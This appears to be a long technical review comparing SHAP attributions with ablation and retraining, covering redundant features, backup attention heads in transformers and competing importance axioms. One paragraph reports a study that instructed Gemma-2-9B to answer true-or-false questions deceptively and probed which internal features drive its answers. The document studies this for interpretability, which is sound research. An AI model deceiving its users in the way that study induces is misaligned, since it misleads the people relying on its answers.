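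The ablation losses are all zero at the start, so they don't show which group to remove first. Shapley values of retrained performance distinguish the groups. If wording and links each explain one unit of variance, we calculate that the embedding gets 1 and each hand-made group gets 0.5. Removing the lowest-scoring group first leaves the fewest groups, but it keeps the embedding that the engineer wanted to stop paying for. The engineer should therefore try removing the embedding first, whatever its score.

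A safer approach is to use SHAP to choose which input to try removing next, then retrain the model to check whether it can do without that input. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well a model will perform after fine-tuning, selects its inputs this way. In each round, it removes the feature with the weakest SHAP results, retrains, and accepts the removal only if the cross-validated error stays within a fixed tolerance. It started with more than 50 candidate features and kept 24. Checking the error after each removal prevents two near-copies from being removed in succession, but small losses could still accumulate if the tolerance applies to each round separately.

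Retraining after every removal would be too slow for Pinterest, where a single run typically takes days. Arun and colleagues assemble nested sets of weak features and shuffle each set as a whole in the frozen model. With three million test records, each extra shuffling experiment takes 41 seconds. They retrain the model without a set only if that set passes the shuffling test, and then try the best candidates on live users.

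The grouped test should usually be conservative. Shuffled values carry no information about the individual case, so an ideal model retrained without them could do at least as well as the frozen model does with them. If a set passes, the model can therefore probably be retrained without it and perform about as well, though a set that fails might also be removable if other inputs can compensate.

In Pinterest's ranking model, a set of eight features passed every stage. Removing them cut the number of trainable parameters by 29.9 per cent, with no statistically significant fall in closeups, clickthroughs or saved images during a three-week live test. For a search model with 111 features, Arun and colleagues tested removing sets of 32, 48 and 59. All three sets passed both the grouped test and retraining, with almost no difference in accuracy. But removing the set of 59 made one of the company's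 secondary measures worse in a live test, so Pinterest removed 48 features instead.

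## Redundant components inside a neural network

If someone disables one component of a large language model, the other components often make up for part of its contribution immediately, even without retraining. A component can therefore contribute a lot to the output even though removing it has little effect, so ranking components by contribution and ranking them by the effect of removal can give different orders, as happens with input groups.

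Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long vector of numbers. This vector passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head gives a weight to each earlier token and copies information from those with high weights. The MLP transforms the vector at one position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, which are scores for every possible next token.

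Each component's input is the sum of what earlier components have added. Disabling one head therefore changes the input to later heads, which can change their output in the same forward pass (a single run of the model). This could not happen in the three-group example, which had nothing between the inputs and the output.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes an early example of redundancy in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In a sentence such as "Anna and Paul went to the beach, and Paul gave a towel to", the correct next word is "Anna". A few attention heads, which the paper calls name movers, copy the right name to the output. Other heads, called backup name movers, normally do little of this copying but take it over when the name movers are disabled.

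McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

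Part of the difference came from a later attention layer, which contributed more once an earlier one was disabled. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer but lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly contributed 1.0 to the logit would thus reduce it by only about 0.3.

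McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested dropout as the cause, since it would reward having backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components, which would also reward backups.

Later work showed that the effect is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) disabled individual heads in models of several sizes and families, using ordinary text instead of one special task. Other parts of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, by varying amounts.

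The compensation also seems to have several mechanisms. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39 per cent of the compensation for disabling the name movers to two heads that suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. With the name movers disabled, these heads have less to suppress. The backup heads instead pay more attention to a name when the name movers are no longer promoting it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measures how backup heads in GPT-2 Small compensate for disabled name movers. In the intact model, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Disabling the three main name movers cut the lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the name movers while holding the backups at their usual output lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so the backups' response caused some of the recovery.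 Disabling the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

A simplified case shows how different measures score a backup head. Suppose a main head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, a backup head adds 1 only if the main head is disabled, and a third head never adds anything. We calculated the Shapley values with the heads as players and the logit as the payoff.

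| Head | Contribution in the intact model | Loss when disabled alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Shapley value distinguishes the backup head from the irrelevant head, because it includes subsets in which the main head is absent. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects in the intact model.

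The paper's method takes less compute than calculating Shapley values. It disables the main heads, then measures how much this increases the effect of disabling each remaining head. On the name task, this separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score calculated on the intact model. Disabling other sets of three heads instead caused similar damage but lowered the AUC to 0.40, so the method was not just picking heads that respond to any disruption.

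The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The growth score correlated positively with each head's measured share of the repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Substitutes or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a later "backup" component always responds in proportion to the signal from an earlier one, rather than switching on when the earlier one fails. In their account, ablation only reveals this response. They call the later component a counterweight if its contribution rises as the earlier signal weakens.

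Suppose an early component adds 5 to the right answer's logit, and a later one adds −0.4 times that amount. The intact total is 5 − 2 = 3. Disabling the first component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 3 even though the component directly contributed 5. The difference of 2 arises because the later component stops subtracting 2, but it can look as if another component had compensated for the loss. The late MLPs in the Hydra study seem to behave this way.

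Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. The team moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured what later units contributed at each step. A straight line fitted to three of the steps predicted the contributions at the steps in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. If a backup had switched on at some threshold, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. The team tested 81 later units, of which 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights.

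In Ahmad and colleagues' work on GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded linearly to the signal. All seven were counterweights, meaning that they would contribute more if the signal were weaker. This contradicts Gong and colleagues less than it might seem to, because a head can be a counterweight even if it already helps in the intact model. Heads that go from 0.57 to 1.68 could fit that description. However, Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied a single task, and they claim a linear response only for signals within the normal range. Setting a neuron to zero can take it outside that range.

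Counterweights also complicate the joint removal test. In the numerical example, disabling the first component loses 3, disabling the counterweight gains 2, and disabling both loses 3. The joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses (3 − 2 = 1), although neither component can replace the other. An excess joint loss is therefore weaker evidence of redundancy for components inside a network than for inputs. If disabling one component alone improves the output, a counterweight is a likely explanation.

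### Gradients compared with ablation

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared two rankings of the components in small transformers. Each model had 20 components, with four attention heads and one MLP in each of its four layers. Ye trained the models to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven numbers, then tested them on sequences of eight to eleven.

One ranking used the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a tiny change in a component's weights. The other used frozen-model ablation, in which Ye replaced a component's output with its average and recorded the fall in the share of sequences that the model got entirely right. This comparison tests gradients, not SHAP, because a gradient describes only small changes around the intact model.

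For reversal, the mean Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was 0.72 over nine training runs with different random seeds. For sorting, it was 0.27 over ten runs, and one run gave −0.18.

Ye attributes the low agreement on sorting to redundancy. Among components that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, disabling one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while disabling all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage one would predict from the individual results.

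That ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss from one component. If losses added up, removing two components would cause a loss of 6.2 points, and the joint loss is about seven times that. Ye does not state how many components were in each joint removal, but there were probably more than two. Ye counts 35 attention heads of this kind over the ten sorting runs, or 3.5 per run. By our calculation, the additive prediction is then about 10.9 points, and the joint loss is four times as large. In a separate test, disabling only the top two such components caused a loss of 25.4 points, which is also about four times the additive prediction of 6.2.

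A fourfold excess is still large, but the excess varied a lot between runs. In one run, removing the components separately slightly improved accuracy, while removing them together reduced it from 73 per cent to zero. In another, the average separate loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, less than twice the average separate loss. Ye also selected these components partly for their low ablation ranks, so chance probably made some of the separate losses look smaller than they were.

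The excess could occur without redundancy, because accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right. Suppose three components each add 1 to the right answer's lead and the rest of the network subtracts 1, for a lead of 2. Disabling any one component reduces the lead to 1 and the answer stays right, while disabling all three reduces it to −1 and makes the answer wrong. The effects on the logits add up exactly and no component compensates for another, but the joint loss of accuracy is far greater than the sum of the individual losses. The study of backup heads avoids this problem because it measured the lead itself.

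Besides redundancy, a component's position in the network could make gradients and ablation disagree. In the sorting models, the average gradient for attention heads was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the fourth. Most of the heads that gradients overrated were in the second layer, and most of those they underrated were in the fourth. Position therefore explains part of a component's gradient rank, whatever the component does.

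Shapley values would be feasible to compute for models this small. Twenty components have about a million subsets, and each subset requires running the model but not retraining it. Computing them would show whether averaging over subsets gives the second-layer heads more credit than single ablation does.

### When SHAP explains a probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to features inside GPT-2 Small. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of many features, most of which are zero for any given text. Individual features often correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern, which single neurons rarely do. The autoencoder can convert the features back into an approximation of the original vector, so researchers can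 change one feature and run the rest of the language model on the resulting vector.

SHAP explains an output, and Xie and Al-Moubayed used the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. They trained two probes to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The linear probe was right about 76 per cent of the time, and the other, a small neural network, about 74 per cent. The comparison used the 116 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5 per cent of reviews.

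They then increased one feature at a time in GPT-2 itself, an intervention known as steering, and measured how much the model's logit for "wonderful" changed relative to its logit for "awful".

| Comparison | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| SHAP and two gradient-based methods, compared with each other | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| SHAP for the linear probe and the size of the steering effect | 0.26 |
| SHAP for the neural probe and the size of the steering effect | 0.28 |

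The first row covers only the neural probe, because the three methods give identical values for a linear one. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they identify what causes the model's behaviour. That seems right, since the methods all explain the same probe and could share its faults.

The low correlation with steering is harder to interpret because SHAP explained the probe, while the intervention changed the language model, GPT-2. A probe learns whatever features predict sentiment in the training reviews, and GPT-2 may not use the same features to choose its next word. Even perfect SHAP values for the probe could therefore fail to predict the effects of steering GPT-2.

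Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in Google's Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe to detect whether each statement was true. They ranked autoencoder features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10.

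Tiwari and colleagues also disabled equally large sets of features from each part of the rankings. Disabling features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model changed up to 27 per cent of answers. Disabling features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, though it shifted the probe's output more, and disabling random features changed 1 per cent. On statements that had not been used for the rankings, the rates were 12, 8.5 and 1 per cent, so the difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller.

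The alignment ranking ignored how active each feature was. Sixteen features selected for both alignment and activity changed 18 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for the 16 best-aligned features. SHAP attributions also depend on activity, so they might predict the model's behaviour better than probe weights do, even though they explain only the probe.

The averaging in the GPT-2 study may have weakened its correlations as well. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed SHAP values over 2,000 reviews and then took the absolute value of the result, instead of averaging absolute values. For the linear probe, the signed average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same data set, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The SHAP averages had almost no correlation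 with the direction of the steering effects (−0.05 for the linear probe), but this is weak evidence about SHAP itself.

SHAP values for single reviews avoid this problem, but they too agreed only weakly with interventions. Among the features active in a review, their correlation with the size of the effect of disabling a feature was 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural one. Their correlations with the direction of the effect were 0.14 and 0.09. Some of this weakness may come from the measure of GPT-2's behaviour. When Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the difference between the two logits moved the expected way in only 77 per cent of cases.

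Redundancy could still play a part. The linear probe has the same kind of penalty as a lasso, so it may give little weight to a feature that GPT-2 uses heavily if another feature is a near-copy. GPT-2's later layers can also counteract a change made in the middle of the network, whereas the probe has no later layers. But steering adds to a feature instead of removing it, so compensation is more likely to come from counterweights that oppose the change than from backups, which would have nothing to replace.

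One way to remove the mismatch would be to calculate SHAP values for GPT-2's own logit difference, with the autoencoder's features as the players. If both methods disabled features in the same way, SHAP and single ablation would differ only in how they weight the subsets. Any remaining disagreement for a given review would have to come from redundancy or other interactions between the features.

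## Whether a redundant group should count as important

Better data and more careful aggregation would settle some of the disagreements described so far, but researchers would still differ over what score a redundant group deserves. For example, suppose the spam filter's wording group explains 1 unit of variance in the outcome, and an independent sender group explains 0.4. A mistake in the data pipeline then stores several identical copies of the wording group under different names. The table gives three scores for each copy, assuming that retraining always finds the best model.

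| Score | Wording, stored once | Stored twice | Stored four times | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-group-out ablation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of retrained performance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Largest contribution to any subset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Copies of the wording group add no information about spam, but ablation ranks wording last once there are two copies. Shapley values rank it last once there are three, with 0.33 for each copy. Its largest contribution stays at 1 however many copies there are.

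### The case for sharing the credit

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, object that an ablation study would dismiss two perfectly correlated features even if both predict the outcome well. They propose SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), in which the payoff for a set of features is how much the fitted model's expected loss falls when those features are available, compared with always predicting the average. SAGE does not retrain the model. It averages the model's predictions over the absent features, conditional on the present ones.

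They use importance scores to predict how well a model would perform with only some of its features. The sum of those features' scores, plus a constant, should approximate that performance. Ablation scores predict it well when at most one feature is missing, and scores from single-feature models do so when at most one is present. Shapley values are a compromise across all subsets, fitted by weighted least squares.

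With two copies of the wording group, the ablation scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, and the constant is 1. By our calculation, these imply that a model with no inputs would still explain 1 unit of variance. The single-group scores of 1, 1 and 0.4 add up to 2.4 units for the full set, which actually explains 1.4. Shapley values give the correct explained variance for the full set, the empty set and the set with both copies removed. But they are 0.5 too low whenever exactly one copy is present, so an engineer who relied on them would expect to lose 0.5 by deleting one copy, when the true loss is zero.

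With conditional averaging, SAGE gives exact copies equal scores even if the fitted model uses only one of them. Covert and colleagues' practical algorithm uses interventional averaging instead, so it gives zero to a copy that the model ignores.

*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) adds that leave-one-out scores ignore most subsets of features and, when features are dependent, don't add up to the model's total performance. Two features can get the same score even though one is more useful in small sets. In our test case, each copy of the wording group scores zero, and so would a group of random numbers. The paper calls such ties a violation of symmetry, but the usual symmetry axiom only requires that features that contribute equally get equal scores, and leave-one-out scores satisfy that.

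### An experiment with planted copies

In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) planted near-copies in simulated data to see how much credit each method would give them. They trained a forecasting network on eight input series. Two were equally noisy versions of a hidden signal that drove the target, and the other six were noise. Each player in their Shapley calculation was one series at one time step. They removed a player by replacing its value with the training average, and the payoff was the negative squared error.

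They then compared the pair's total credit with its joint value, the rise in error from removing both series together. The figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Correlation between the copies | Shapley credit, % of joint value | Leave-one-out credit, % of joint value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104 ± 8 | 50 ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109 ± 10 | 42 ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72 ± 47 | 84 ± 32 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the 50 per cent figure to the remaining copy, which they say compensates for the missing one. But they did not retrain the network, so it could not give the remaining copy more weight. A linear model that divides its weight equally between two copies produces the same figure. Replacing one copy with its average removes half the signal and raises squared error by 0.25, while replacing both raises it by 1, so the two separate increases add up to half the joint increase.

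Retraining would widen the gap. For a linear model and a correlation of 0.98, we calculate that the two leave-one-out losses would add up to 2 per cent of the joint value. They would stay slightly above zero because averaging two noisy copies estimates the signal slightly better than using one copy.

The Shapley result also depends on the choice of players. When Zhao and colleagues made each whole series a player, the pair received 347 per cent of its joint value on average, split unevenly between the two near-copies. They point out that removing the entire history of one near-copy gives the network inputs far from anything in the data. Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the right total only over all players, so a redundant pair's share can differ from its joint value.

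Zhao and colleagues deleted inputs from the highest score to the lowest, using real data on climate, transformer temperatures and exchange rates, and tracked how quickly the forecasts got worse. When they replaced deleted inputs with averages, the Shapley ranking did better than the leave-one-out ranking in 26 of 27 runs. When they used values predicted from the remaining inputs instead, it did better in only 11. This second procedure lets the remaining inputs substitute for the deleted ones, which is somewhat closer to what retraining does. They leave the reason for the change open.

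### The case against Shapley values

Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman take the opposite view in *Feature Importance*. They agree that a leave-one-out score of zero could mislead someone into thinking a copied feature is irrelevant. But they consider the score technically correct, because deleting the feature does not reduce accuracy, and they argue that Shapley values do not solve the problem.

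One reason is the dilution in the table above, where each copy's share shrinks as copies are added. Another is that Shapley values can credit a feature that has no role of its own. Suppose the outcome depends on several identical features, and another feature is an exact copy of them but has a coefficient of zero. Its leave-one-out score is zero, while its Shapley value can be large. The paper's formula gives it all of the explained variance, which seems to be a slip, since Shapley values must divide that total equally among the copies, but the extra feature still gets an equal share.

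Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write that assigning shared credit to a proxy "is not an error", because the proxy does help when the original is unavailable. Crediting the proxy is therefore a fault only if importance should describe the equation that produced the outcome rather than the information each input carries.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also question whether the Shapley axioms suit statistics at all:

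- The axioms refer to every subset of features, although most subsets produce poor models that nobody would use.
- They require the scores to add up to the total, although there is no reason to expect this when features interact.
- The scores have no direct meaning. If one feature's Shapley value is ten times another's, it is unclear in what sense it is ten times as important.

Two copies of the wording group illustrate the last objection. Each copy gets 0.5, but removing one loses nothing, removing both loses 1, and either one alone explains 1, so no change to the inputs makes a difference of 0.5. The objection about poor subsets seems weaker, at least for an engineer who is considering a much smaller model. Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves say that exploring smaller models is the real benefit of Shapley values. However, an accurate estimate of those values may require refitting the model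 thousands of times.

They propose three axioms of their own. A feature's importance should be zero exactly when the best prediction does not depend on that feature. Its importance should not change with its correlation with the other features. In a linear model, its importance should equal its squared coefficient. Shapley values violate the first axiom because they give credit to a redundant copy that the best prediction does not use. Neither Shapley values nor leave-one-out scores satisfy the second in general.

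To satisfy all three, they define a decorrelated version of LOCO, the single-feature form of leave-one-group-out ablation. It is the score that LOCO would give if the feature were independent of the rest. Let $x$ be the feature, $z$ the other features, $\mu(x,z)$ the best prediction and $\mu_0(z)$ its average over $x$ with $z$ held fixed. The score is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}\iint \bigl(\mu(x,z)-\mu_0(z)\bigr)^2\,p(x)\,p(z)\,dx\,dz.$$

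For $A$, $B$ and $C$ in the three-group example, this correction gives 1, 1 and 0.25 at any correlation short of perfect. But the integral covers combinations of $x$ and $z$ that hardly ever occur, so the model has to extrapolate there. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, another feature was roughly three times the square of the feature of interest, which left large empty regions in the data, and the estimated score came out much too small. They call the correction "a Faustian bargain" and recommend normalised LOCO instead, which divides the loss by the feature's remaining variance.

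These axioms also give no definite answer when the copies are exact. The best prediction can use either copy of the wording group or any mixture of the two, so we can't say whether it depends on the first copy, or with what coefficient. Verdinelli and Wasserman would say that nobody can estimate the importance of either copy, and they admit that choosing between this answer and the Shapley answer is a matter of opinion.

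*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes a similar argument about the axioms, that importance need not be free of correlation because this depends on what one wants it to capture. *Disentangled Feature Importance* challenges the recommended measure in practice. In its simulated linear model, both ordinary and normalised LOCO gave the important feature a lower score when its correlation with another feature was 0.8. In theory, the normalised score should not change in a linear model, so its fall probably comes from estimation. Verdinelli and Wasserman also found this kind of bias when they estimated the score with standard random forests.

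Supporters of leave-out measures can also answer the complaint about missed copies without averaging over subsets. Like the joint removal test, *iLOCO* (2025) compares removing two features separately with removing them together. Its score is the sum of the separate losses minus the joint loss, so a strongly negative score indicates an important pair that overlaps. With two copies of the wording group, the score is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. With three copies, removing any two causes no loss, so every pair scores zero and the redundancy goes undetected unless all three are removed together.

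### Keeping full credit for every copy

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, reject both giving redundant inputs zero importance and dividing the importance among them. They distinguish between explaining a model and explaining a natural phenomenon, such as a disease. A scientist who suspects that one biological mechanism causes a disease might measure many proteins that the mechanism affects. Shapley values would then give each protein less credit as the scientist measured more of them.

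Their example has three independent yes-or-no features. The outcome is "yes" if $f_1$ is "yes" and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is too. With mutual information (how much the features reduce uncertainty about the outcome) as the payoff, the Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After three extra copies of $f_1$ are added to the data, each version of $f_1$ gets only 0.15, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18 and rank highest. Summing the values of the four versions would put $f_1$ first again, at about 0.60, but a scientist studying proteins may not know which features to group together.

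Catav and colleagues start from three axioms. A feature's importance must be at least its last-in contribution. Adding other features to the data must never lower it. And it must be the smallest score that meets these two conditions. Only one formula satisfies all three:

$$I(f) = \max_{S \subseteq F}\bigl[v(S \cup \{f\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. To see why, take any subset $S$ and delete every feature except $f$ and the members of $S$. In this reduced data set, the last-in contribution of $f$ is what it adds to $S$, so its importance must be at least that much. Putting the deleted features back cannot lower it. The importance of $f$ is therefore at least as large as its contribution to every subset, and the smallest such score is the maximum.

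Scores from this measure need not add up to total performance. The two wording copies and the sender group score 1, 1 and 0.4, which add up to 2.4, although together they explain only 1.4. Two independent groups worth 1 each would also score 1 and 1, so a reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether both groups are needed. The measure is also not additive across payoffs, because a feature may contribute most to different subsets in different games.

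If the inputs overlap but never help each other, a group always contributes most when it is added first. Catav and colleagues' formula then equals this first-in contribution, which requires only one training run per group. The formula and the first-in contribution differ when inputs are useful only in combination. For example, if the outcome is whether two yes-or-no features differ, neither feature predicts it alone, but the formula gives each full credit.

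There is also an objection to crediting features for information they provide only in combination with others. Suppose a thermometer's reading depends on both a patient's fever and the temperature of the room. On its own, room temperature reveals nothing about the fever, but it helps to correct the reading, so the axiom about last-in contributions requires it to have positive importance. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) drops this axiom so that only features with a suitable causal connection to the outcome receive importance. Room temperature has no such connection to fever, but someone designing a fever detector would presumably still want to measure it.

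The maximum is also hard to estimate. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and searching only some of them can miss the largest contribution. Limited data tends to make the estimate too high, because the largest of many noisy values is likely to be one that chance has inflated.

### Using the smallest contribution to detect redundancy

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores a feature by its smallest contribution, whereas Catav and colleagues use the largest. The method is for selecting features, and a feature is redundant if it adds nothing once all the others are present. Shapley values cannot identify such features, because a redundant feature can still contribute to smaller subsets.

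In one example, a signal passes along a chain from $X_1$ to $X_2$ to $X_3$ to the outcome, and each step adds noise. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add no information about the outcome, yet the Shapley values of the three inputs are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. The least that each input contributes when added to any subset of the others is 0, 0 and 1, respectively, so only $X_3$ is worth keeping.

Zheng and Raskutti prove that a feature's smallest contribution is zero exactly when its last-in contribution is zero, provided that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. With unlimited data, MinShap therefore selects the same features as LOCO. Any advantage over LOCO would come when the data are noisy. LOCO relies on one comparison per feature. MinShap adds features in many random orders, retrains at each step, and keeps a feature only if its smallest contribution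 exceeds a threshold based on the noise.

Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with LOCO on simulated data with 20 features and 3,000 cases. In the mainly linear setting, the sets of features that MinShap selected in different runs had an average overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for LOCO, which tended to keep irrelevant features. But when they repeated LOCO on random halves of the data and kept the features it selected most often, it was about as consistent as MinShap and, in most settings, almost as accurate. Much of MinShap's advantage may therefore come from repeating the test, although MinShap took less time than the repeated LOCO. With small samples, MinShap missed more of the useful features, and ordinary LOCO did better overall.

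On California house-price data, MinShap with a random forest kept only latitude, longitude and median income, while LOCO kept seven of the eight features. The forest's squared error was 0.346 with the three features and 0.320 with the seven, about 7 per cent lower, so at least some of the features MinShap discarded were useful to the forest. With XGBoost, the difference was under 1 per cent.

The thermometer example violates the condition the proof relies on. Room temperature adds nothing by itself, so its smallest contribution is zero, but it becomes useful once the reading is available. MinShap would discard it and make the detector worse. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such cases by assuming that the outcome does not cause any of the inputs, an assumption that fails here because the fever affects the reading. They also assume that effects do not cancel by chance.

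Exact copies cause a different problem. Both copies of the wording group have a smallest contribution of zero, so MinShap would select only the sender group and lose 1 of the 1.4 units that the inputs explain. Zheng and Raskutti's method finds the smallest sufficient set only if that set is unique, and here there are two, because the sender group can be paired with either copy. As with ablation, the analyst has to delete one copy and test again.

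### Matching the measure to the question

In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show how the choice arises in practice. They trained a random forest on 731 days of data to predict daily bicycle hire from 12 features, including temperature, season and day of the week. The forest explained 90 per cent of the variance on test data. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature without retraining, ranked the features differently from LOCO. The paper gives two inconsistent accounts of LOCO's top six features, but both include temperature and season.

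Ewald and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering what each score implies. A high permutation score shows that this forest relies on a feature, though the feature may share its information with others or even be unrelated to bicycle hire. A non-zero LOCO score shows that the feature adds information once all the others are known, as long as both models are close to ideal. They conclude that six features, including season and month, add information in this way. With only 731 days of data, some of these scores could be noise, since an estimated loss is rarely exactly zero even for a useless feature.

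They also simulated a case with known answers. $X_2$ is a near-copy of $X_1$, and neither affects the outcome. $X_4$ is a near-copy of $X_3$, and the outcome is $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus noise. A linear model with interactions learned the term $0.36X_1 - 0.36X_2$, which almost cancels in unshuffled data. Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, so permutation importance counted both as important. Those scores describe the model correctly but are wrong as a guide to what affects the outcome.

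LOCO singled out $X_5$. Feature $X_4$ also adds a little information that $X_3$ lacks, although Ewald and colleagues state that only $X_5$ adds information beyond the other features. By our calculation, removing $X_4$ raises squared error by about 0.02, one per cent of the increase from removing $X_5$. But the full model's error is only about 0.01, so removing $X_4$ would triple it. Redundancy can thus make a feature look negligible next to the others even when a precise model still needs it.

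Suppose the trained spam filter happens to use only the first of two copies of the wording inputs. Four measures of performance then give four different sets of scores.

| Question | Measure | First copy | Second copy | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this filter use? | Loss when the group is set to its average, without retraining | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| What information do the data contain? | Performance of a model trained on the group alone | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
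| Which single group can go? | Leave-one-group-out ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| How should the groups share the credit? | Shapley value of retrained performance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Interventional SHAP also measures what the filter uses, but in terms of its output instead of its error. The auditor needs this kind of measurement to explain a blocked message.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend testing an input alone to see whether it could be a cheap substitute for the full set, and using leave-one-out scores to decide whether to pay for another measurement. They recommend Shapley values for dividing credit among several correlated measurements that capture the same thing.

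Often the real question is whether particular inputs can replace others. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know whether a certain set of biomarkers can replace another biomarker. The doctor can find out by comparing a model trained on that set with one trained on the set plus the other biomarker. The engineer who wants to stop paying for the embedding could do the same with the ten hand-made features, without ranking any groups.

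## What a rank correlation between the two can show

*Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a ρ of 0.54 between its SHAP and ablation rankings of share indicators. This correlation is not enough to confirm the paper's claim that the two methods capture overlapping but distinct information. Two unrelated rankings of only seven groups reach 0.54 fairly often, and two noisy measurements of the same thing could easily correlate that weakly. Similar doubts apply to most other comparisons between an attribution ranking and the effect of an intervention.

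| Case | Items ranked | Attribution | Intervention | ρ | Likely causes of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-group example | 3 | SHAP | Removal, retrained | −1 | Redundancy |
| Chinese shares | 7 | SHAP, summed | Removal, retrained | 0.54 | Chance, noise, overfitting, redundancy |
| GPU jobs | 5 | SHAP, summed | Removal, retrained | 0.70 | Group size, interactions, redundancy |
| Transformers that reverse sequences | 20 | Gradient size | Removal, frozen model | 0.72 | Position in the network |
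| Transformers that sort sequences | 20 | Gradient size | Removal, frozen model | 0.27 | Redundancy, position in the network |
| Features inside GPT-2 | 116 | SHAP for a probe | Steering | 0.26 | SHAP explained the probe, not GPT-2 |

Averaging SHAP values within groups instead of summing them raises ρ to 0.64 for shares and 0.90 for GPU jobs. Only these two cases compare SHAP with retraining on real data. The other rows measure different things, so a lower ρ in one row does not mean that its inputs or components are more redundant.

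### How often chance produces the same value

If the SHAP ranking carried no information about the ablation ranking, every ablation order would be equally likely. We can then count how many orders give a ρ at least as high as the observed one.

Five groups have only 120 possible orders. One matches the SHAP order exactly, and four differ from it by a swap of two neighbours, which makes the squared rank differences add up to 2 and gives ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. So 5 of the 120 orders have a ρ of at least 0.9. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme negative values, so the p-value is 10/120, or 0.08. Fourteen orders have a ρ of at least 0.7, so the summed ranking of GPU jobs has a p-value of 28/120, or 0.23.

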